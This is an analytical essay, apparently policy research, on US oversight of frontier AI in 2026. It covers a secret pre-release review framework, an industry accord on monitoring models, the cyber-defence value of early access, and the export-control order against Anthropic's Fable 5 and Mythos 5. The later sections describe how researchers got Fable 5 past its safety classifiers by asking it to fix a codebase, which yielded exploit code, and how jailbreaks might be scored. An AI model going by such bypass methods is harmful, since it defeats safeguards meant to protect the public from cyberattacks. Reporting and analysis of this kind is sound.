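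Mitchell's sources gave two reasons for the secrecy: national security and the fact that the document keeps changing. National security is a good reason to hide the benchmark, because a developer who knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile state could learn which skills American agencies fear most. It is a much weaker reason to hide who decides, how long they may take and how a developer can object. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have long included public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made much the same distinction to Mitchell. The second reason is weaker still, since agencies routinely amend published rules.

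Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a better defence of the framework. Its columnist argues that critics who compare the framework to drug approval expect too much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. In the columnist's view, its real use is to give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which any government would keep private. This is plausible, but if it is right, the framework is more a procurement arrangement for security agencies than a safety review, and companies should not cite it to reassure their customers.

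Before the briefing, five Democratic senators had sent the administration nine questions in a letter dated 3 August, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), and given it 30 days to respond. They wanted to know the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority, the officials responsible and the procedure for an appeal. They also asked about changes to a model that officials request informally while hinting at export controls, and how officials record such requests. The senators support government action against dangerous models, but they object that customers who can't predict when an American model might become unavailable will make plans that don't depend on it, perhaps by using a Chinese one.

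On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and its signatories include groups that seldom agree, such as Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen. The signatories accept that the government may withhold some portions, but argue that sharing the document only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needs to see it while it writes its own rules. Semafor also found companies worried that unbriefed firms won't volunteer for a review they know so little about.

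The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request documents from federal agencies, and later sued for them. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, announced the lawsuit on the group's website on 2 September. The case is in federal court in Washington, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. In mid-September the group narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for companies that join the new clearinghouse for software flaws, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for these arrangements.

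On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. The government relies on three exemptions to withhold the framework: Exemption 1, for classified information; Exemption 3, for material that another statute protects; and Exemption 5, for privileged material such as internal advice and deliberation.

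This seems inconsistent with what officials said in August. The remark about not broadcasting unclassified things suggests that at least part of the framework was unclassified. Exemption 5 generally protects the discussion that leads to a policy, not the policy an agency adopts, and the White House had called the framework complete. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told Mitchell that final decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". The government might answer that the version of 31 July was still a draft, or that some paragraphs are secret. But it also claims that it can't separate out any passage for release, which is hard to believe of a document that officials presented to a room full of companies. A judge could still order the framework's release.

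The list of withheld records also includes a draft of the executive order dated 24 May. According to Bot Mutiny, the draft contains discussion of legal authorities with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. So officials were still discussing what the law allowed nine days before Trump signed the order.

In mid-October, Conner's list of open questions included whether developers may share models with foreign governments. The administration does not appear to have published the framework since then.

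### Use of the framework since August

The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship model. CBS News reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted it for review. A submission alone doesn't show how long officials took, what they found or whether they asked for changes.

It is unclear whether Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 through the framework, or whether Google did the same with Gemini 4 Argon. Both companies attended the August briefing, and all three models appeared in September. But participation is voluntary, and the order doesn't require the developer or the government to announce a review. Outsiders also can't infer from a model's abilities that it was reviewed, because they don't know the threshold.

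Companies have reasons to take part even if they would rather not. The Mondaq commentary expects the scheme to be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, goes further and treats the June action against Anthropic as a standing threat to all other developers. De Mooy mentions that a company can also advertise that its model completed a 30-day security review. This may reassure customers, although they cannot find out what the review involved.

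### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a second set of voluntary commitments, the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump had told agencies that day to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The accord and the framework briefing therefore involved somewhat different companies.

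The signatories promise four layers of control: monitoring of their models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to see that problems get fixed. They will also meet to set standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length, including a remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

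None of the four layers gives the government access to a model, a waiting period or a say in a launch. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, not whether a particular model should be released. A board committee could well hold back a model because of an auditor's report, but the decision would still be the company's.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Department of War's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that the group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. Baker Botts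 describes a first meeting in late October about how existing liability laws, which assign responsibility after harm has happened, could apply to AI companies. The report could recommend changes to pre-release review, but the force's announced tasks do not include approving models.

The accord got its first dates on 3 December, when members of the task force met the signatories, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place, including controls to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

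These milestones all concern how a company supervises itself, and none concerns release. A company could meet them all without showing a model to an official before launch, and the accord gives the government no power to delay a launch if a company misses them. The framework of 31 July is still the relevant document for release decisions, and the December meeting set no date for publishing it.

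## What defenders gain from early access

The flaws a model finds are already in the software, and anyone who looks hard enough can find them. Early access lets defenders look before attackers have a comparable model, but it makes nobody safer until someone fixes the software and its users install the fix. Those steps take most of the time, and an agency with early access can't do most of that work itself.

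### From a flaw to a patched computer

Suppose a cyber-defence agency uses its early access to Heron, Larkfield's fictional model, to examine a program with which 4,000 private clinics book appointments.

1. Heron flags a possible flaw, perhaps within hours, and a person checks that it is real.
2. The agency privately tells the company that makes the program, unless it prefers to keep the flaw for spying.
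3. The company writes a patch, tests that it breaks nothing else and publishes it.
4. Each clinic installs the patch, which may mean shutting down its booking system for an evening.
5. Months later, attackers get a model as good as Heron, find the same flaw and break into the clinics that never got round to step 4.

Finding flaws used to be the slow part of securing software, but in May 2026 Anthropic wrote that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, report and patch the flaws that AI models find. Some volunteers who maintain open-source software had asked the company to send reports more slowly. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research on why these volunteers are so stretched. In 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year.

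Someone who finds a flaw conventionally waits 90 days before publishing it, or until about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Anthropic says a serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because this figure presumably covers only bugs already fixed, and after a few months of scanning those would mostly be the ones that were quick to fix.

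Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that hackers can now use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. It also cites the security firm Mandiant's finding that patches arrive an average of seven days after exploits. A clinic that is slow to update may therefore be in danger well before attackers have a model as good as Heron.

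The agency in the example can do only the first two steps. It can't rewrite the company's program or install anything at the clinics. The government has more power over its own computers. A directive from CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency, gives federal bodies as little as three days to fix critical flaws, according to Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative*. But a security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* says agencies are missing deadlines to fix flaws on CISA's list of more than 1,600 that attackers are known to have used.

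### How much a head start protects

A longer lead lets users patch more systems before attackers catch up. As a purely illustrative calculation, suppose users patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* days. The share protected by a lead of *t* days is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*). If *h* is 60, a 30-day lead protects about 29% of systems and a 90-day lead about 65%.

The 60-day half-life is an assumption, so the table also shows a faster and a slower one. The first figure in each cell applies if users can start installing patches on the first day of the lead. The second applies if they must wait 30 days, which covers 16 days to find, check and report the flaw and Anthropic's two weeks to write the patch.

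| Lead over attackers | Half-life of 30 days | Half-life of 60 days | Half-life of 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% / 0% | 29% / 0% | 11% / 0% |
| 90 days | 88% / 75% | 65% / 50% | 29% / 21% |
| 120 days | 94% / 88% | 75% / 65% | 37% / 29% |
| 210 days | 99% / 98% | 91% / 88% | 55% / 50% |

A 30-day lead protects nobody once time for discovery is included, so a government testing window of that length is too short to get much private software patched, although it can add to a longer lead. At the middle speed, extending the lead from 90 to 120 days raises protection from 50% to 65%. Halving the half-life with a 90-day lead raises protection to 75%, so in this example officials would gain more by speeding up repairs than by delaying a launch for another month.

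Patching speeds vary more than this curve assumes. Browsers mostly update themselves within days, while some factory machines never get a patch, so the figures for long leads are probably too high for old industrial equipment. Protecting 65% of systems also prevents less than 65% of the harm, because attackers can look for the systems that remain unprotected. They may also find flaws that defenders missed.

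### How long the lead lasts

A developer can preserve defenders' head start by keeping a model private, but only until someone else releases a comparable one. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already made a jump similar to Mythos Preview's in UK AISI's tests.

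Open-weight models matter most for this calculation because attackers can use them without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026, estimates defenders' "preparation time", which is how long they have before an open-weight model catches up. The institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for older closed models that performed about as well.

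On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step network attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's model was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the network attack. AISI therefore estimates that these open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

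At the middle patching speed, with the 30 days allowed for discovery, a four-month lead protects about 65% of systems and a seven-month lead about 88%. A ten-month lead, the upper figure from 2025, would protect 96%. If the lag keeps shrinking, defenders will have to patch faster to protect the same share of systems.

AISI regards the long attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, and it thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models. It also says the result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Adding the estimated 4 to 7 months to April 2026 would suggest an open model as good as Mythos Preview between August and November, but AISI did not make this forecast.

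A later test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by UK AISI and its American counterpart gave defenders some reassurance. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at developing exploits. However, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who has to wait several months for an open model may then afford many more attempts.

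### What the programmes have found and fixed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has published the most figures. In their first weeks with Mythos Preview, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

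Anthropic also scans open-source software itself, with much less impressive results. According to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of these flaws, or about 12%.

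That percentage understates what maintainers will eventually fix, since some reports were only days old. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of those flaws may not be real. But a fix counts as soon as the project releases it, even if users have not installed it. Anthropic also says that it and its partners have confirmed many more flaws than they have had the capacity to report.

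The worked example assumed that every flaw gets a patch after 30 days. If only one flaw in eight got a patch in time, and each flaw affected the same number of systems, a 90-day lead would protect about 6% of vulnerable installations instead of half. Better detection won't do much to increase the share of flaws that get patched in time.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data they could not check. He also rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic's dashboard now partly addresses his complaint about checking by listing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later confirm that Anthropic did not alter the details. Outsiders still can't verify findings that remain secret. According to Anthropic's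 *About this dashboard* (2026), three of the dashboard's totals fell in November after the company discovered that many reported findings were duplicates.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, puts more emphasis on writing patches. In one part, Patch the Planet, the security firm Trail of Bits and other researchers check the models' findings and work with maintainers on fixes. As of October, OpenAI's *Daybreak* listed 41 open-source projects, 858 issues, 263 patches and 143 patches that maintainers had accepted. OpenAI had published the same totals in August, so they were probably out of date. The two companies' success rates aren't comparable, because OpenAI's 858 issues were findings that still needed checking, while Anthropic counts reports it has sent.

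Daybreak also includes Codex Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. By June, OpenAI said that people had marked more than 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed and that software had judged another 500,000 fixed. These totals are far larger than the 143 accepted patches, but OpenAI does not say how many of the findings were serious, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the automatic judgements.

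Anthropic has seen a similar difference. Customers using its scanning product with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The company says they were fast mainly because they were repairing their own code and didn't need to persuade a volunteer to do it.

The White House (2026) launched the government's programme, Gold Eagle, on 14 July under Executive Order 14409. It is a clearinghouse for software flaws, and is meant to receive and check reports, remove duplicates and prioritise fixes. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War work on it with companies that take part voluntarily. In August, CISA introduced software that sorts the reports and passes suitable ones to VINCE, an existing disclosure system (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

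The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun receiving reports of flaws, but didn't say how many it had received or how many flaws had been fixed. No count appears to have been published since, so there is no way to tell whether the clearinghouse has sped up any repairs. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling flaws, asks for repair times from before and after the launch.

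Gold Eagle could still be useful. If 20 companies using similar models find the same flaw in a piece of software, its maintainer would much rather receive one report than 20. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, said that towns and other small operators could learn about dangers they lack the staff to find.

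But Gold Eagle can't make anyone report or fix a flaw. Companies may hesitate to tell the government about unpatched flaws in their products, and the law that shields them from liability for sharing such information was authorised only until 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Moussouris also warned that the Carnegie Mellon University centre that handles VINCE reports has too few analysts for a programme of this size, and that a central store of unpatched flaws is an obvious target for hackers.

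Some critics would prefer the government to leave coordination to industry. Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) cites Glasswing as evidence that developers and software makers can organise disclosure under shared norms without a state-run clearinghouse. Glasswing shows that they can find flaws without one, but its 12% patch rate for open-source reports is weaker support for leaving the rest of the process to them. However, Gold Eagle has not published better results.

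### Defenders without the model

A restricted release also keeps the tool from most of the people it is supposed to help. Glasswing grew to roughly 200 organisations in June, when Anthropic added about 150 in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. OpenAI argues that such capabilities should not be limited to a few organisations, although it also reserves its most permissive models for approved users.

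Anthropic responds by choosing partners whose software many others depend on. For most partners in the June group, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The clinics in the example don't need Heron if the maker of their booking program has it and sends them a patch. OpenAI extends this approach by letting security companies use its models in the products they sell, so customers benefit without direct access to the models.

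Restricted early access works badly for software that only its owner can examine. A hospital that wrote its own records system can't get a patch for it from a vendor such as Microsoft, and the hospital may not be important enough to join a restricted programme. It can use a generally available model, which Anthropic says already finds large numbers of flaws, but attackers can use the same model.

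How much a longer restriction harms that hospital depends on when attackers catch up. Suppose an open model as good as Heron will appear 120 days after Heron's first partners get access. If Larkfield opens Heron to everyone after 30 days, the hospital has 90 days to prepare. If Larkfield waits 90 days, the hospital has only 30, which the table suggests is too few to protect anything. Every other defender outside the programme also loses preparation time when the restriction lasts longer.

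That reasoning assumes that Heron's safeguards work. If attackers can get around them on the day of general release, they gain the model when the hospital does, and an early release only shortens the partners' lead. The case for holding a model back therefore depends heavily on how good its safeguards are. In May Anthropic judged that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public less than three weeks later.

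## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on sale on 9 June 2026. It launched Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, the same day, but only to trusted partners. On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers that night. Lutnick allowed some American organisations to have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day.

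### The letter of 12 June

Officials apparently tried persuasion first. Axios' *Scoop* cites an unnamed official who said the administration sent the letter after failing to get Anthropic to pause the release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports a similar on-the-record account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic's two main statements on the affair don't mention any such request.

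The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls it a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals. The letter's actual wording, which Bloomberg obtained, is slightly different. Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any destination or any "foreign person", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of the Bloomberg report. Under those terms, foreigners could use the models once Anthropic had a licence, and Lutnick explained how to apply for one. But the requirement took effect at once and had no end date, so it worked as a ban for the time being. The Miami Herald reports that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

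Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be true if he named a danger without offering supporting facts, which fits Anthropic's complaint that the letter lacked specific details.

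Anthropic, Sacks and officials who spoke to reporters said the order was issued because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The published extracts of the letter do not mention this. Unnamed sources first identified the finder as Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic confirmed this on 30 June.

### How one letter can impose a licence requirement

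The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters can normally use published rules, including a list of controlled items sorted by category, to work out whether they need a licence.

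BIS can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign person in the world. It was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

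The procedure has few internal checks. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global (2026)). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter, so Commerce could impose the licence requirement alone.

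Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first is a section of the 2018 act that authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

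Neither ground fits the order well. The second concerns certain countries, but the order also applied to a programmer in Canada. On the first, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. Their letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) contains twelve questions, including what would persuade the department to withdraw the order and who would decide.

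### Why Americans lost access too

US export law can apply even when nothing crosses a border. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled design to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so the rule does not apply to many immigrants.

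Because of this rule, Anthropic could not comply just by blocking users abroad. It would also have had to identify foreign persons among its users in the United States, including its own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The problem is worse when customers build a model into their own software. Suppose an American insurer summarises claims with Heron, a model from the fictional company Larkfield. Larkfield sees requests from the insurer's account but doesn't know which employee sent each one, and some of the insurer's employees may be foreign persons.

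Even a good nationality check would leave substantial risk. If Heron had 100,000 foreign users inside the United States and a check caught 99% of them, 1,000 would still get through, and each might count as a violation. Wrongly blocking an American would cost Larkfield a little revenue, while wrongly admitting a foreigner could lead to prosecution. A cautious company with only a few hours to respond would probably turn the model off for everyone. With a few weeks, it might keep some customers by making them certify who their users were.

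The shutdown may have been intentional. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. That sounds like a reason to keep the model from everyone, not only foreigners. But one unnamed official's remark isn't enough to establish what Lutnick intended.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

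Fable 5's customers use the model through an interface and never receive its weights. The whole order was lawful only if Commerce can treat such use as an export, which depends on what the department was controlling. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

| What Commerce controls | Who would need a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can see or copy them | Ordinary users never receive them |
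| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive such answers | The order covers whole models, not kinds of answer |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Earlier guidance treats remote use as a service |

The weights are the easiest case, because anyone who has them has the technology itself. But a control on weights would hardly have affected Anthropic's customers. Rozenshtein adds that it could have barred some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Weights were also not on the control list in June 2026. A Biden-era rule would have added them, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

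For ordinary users, the department's own guidance is the main obstacle. BIS gave advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and all three were still on its website in June. For the first, a company asked whether renting out computing capacity was covered and whether the provider had to ask about users' nationality. The bureau decided that the service was not subject to the regulations (BIS). The 2014 opinion, which is closer to Anthropic's case, answered a question about an online store where customers use all the functions of a program without downloading it (BIS, 2014). Mayer Brown reads the three opinions as a consistent position that remote use of software is not an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code.

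The 2011 opinion, which concerned foreign technicians who maintain a cloud company's servers, partly helps Commerce. DeButts (2014) summarises the bureau's view that this work does not export the customers' files to the technicians, but that the regulations would still cover their access to other controlled software or technology. The second point supports the part of the order that dealt with Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who handled the weights, but it doesn't help Commerce with customers who type questions.

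The department's position also conflicts with the regulations on "release." Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

Commerce might reply that users can extract the technology through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can do this with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. Distillation also takes far more questions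 than an ordinary customer asks, so limiting the number of questions would address it better than banning every foreign user.

The department's better argument is that the models' answers may themselves count as technology, which the 2018 act defines to include information necessary to develop, produce or use other items. Working attack code, or instructions for using it, might qualify, and the user who asked for it clearly receives it, which avoids the problem of release. This argument also distinguishes Fable 5 from the software in the old opinions, since an accounting program can't write an attack for its user. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have been aiming only at the models' offensive abilities, and thinks public reports of those abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a risk.

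Yet a control on dangerous answers would justify only a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. He named the two models but did not identify the items their answers might help someone develop or use. Most answers from Fable 5 have nothing to do with hacking. To block every answer, Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous ones from the rest, a point the two sides disputed.

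Critics of the order also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, which suggests members thought BIS lacked that power. This is modest evidence, because the bill had not become law and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

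Anthropic might have had another defence, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated. But this defence would have been awkward to combine with the main argument, since the company would have had to claim both that customers receive nothing controlled when they use Fable 5 and that it had disseminated Fable 5 to the public.

Commerce had a plausible claim to control the weights and an arguable one to control some answers. To justify the whole order, it also needed authority over all remote use, but its claim to that was weak under its own published guidance. Rozenshtein was more favourable to the government, finding at least a "facially plausible" legal framework, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay takes the letter into account and calls its legal backing "novel and uncertain".

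No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose Canadian developers had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports the company's argument that no existing control category covers access to models in the cloud. Legion dropped the case once the controls had ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

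### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic and the government agreed that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked. Sacks claimed that this made a cyber weapon usable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In its view, this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

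Anthropic conceded slightly more in its second, more detailed statement. Amazon's researchers had found a number of vulnerabilities, and in one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

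These tests are good evidence that other models could handle Amazon's examples, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. Someone who could get Fable 5 to examine code freely might choose a much harder target, where Fable 5 would do better than Haiku. Anthropic says the technique unlocked none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. That would resolve the concern, but Anthropic doesn't describe any trials on harder code.

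Part of the disagreement was over what the safeguards were supposed to block. Some of Fable 5's safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic says Amazon's technique got past the blocks in this margin but did not unlock the dangerous abilities the classifiers were meant to protect. It contrasts this with a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour and which nobody had yet found for Fable 5.

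Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can discover them. By Anthropic's description, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two measures. It might score fairly high on the third, since the user mainly had to ask for code fixes. The scheme could help governments decide when to act, but the developers drafting it would be scoring their own products.

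More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director on 14 June. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says they called the threat overstated. The government doesn't appear to have published a technical analysis that would let outsiders check either side's claims. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call from Amazon and said the government had evaluated the risks itself. When committee members asked who had evaluated them, he pointed to CAISI.

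That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers already thought this about the old safeguards on 12 June, the order went against the judgement of the government's own testers. But Anthropic doesn't say when the tests took place, and the claim is its own summary of CAISI's conclusions. CAISI might also have considered the safeguards strong by industry standards but still too weak for this model.

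Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI, private companies and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. This testing did not prevent the dispute, and the technique that alarmed officials did not come from any of the government testers.

Wanting to strengthen the government's defences first is an argument for the order regardless of how serious the bypass was. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview to fix flaws since April, and a few more weeks could have protected some more systems. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were supposed to fix the flaws, although it didn't affect Anthropic's other models.

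Some observers suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use, including in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and there were reportedly no plans for similar orders against comparable models. But *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its models as if they were weapons. These facts make bias a reasonable suspicion, but officials may also have been sincerely alarmed by Amazon's report.

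### The terms of the settlement

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, three days after the order, and talks continued daily. The company trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He attached a list of organisations that no longer needed a licence, and extended the exemption to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counts more than 100 American institutions on the list, including government agencies. Anthropic no longer had to check users' nationality, only which organisation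 they worked for. The list also gave officials a say in who the customers were. Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, although the complaint had been about Fable 5. This makes sense if officials trusted the organisations on the list more than any filter. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safety depended much more on whether its safeguards worked.

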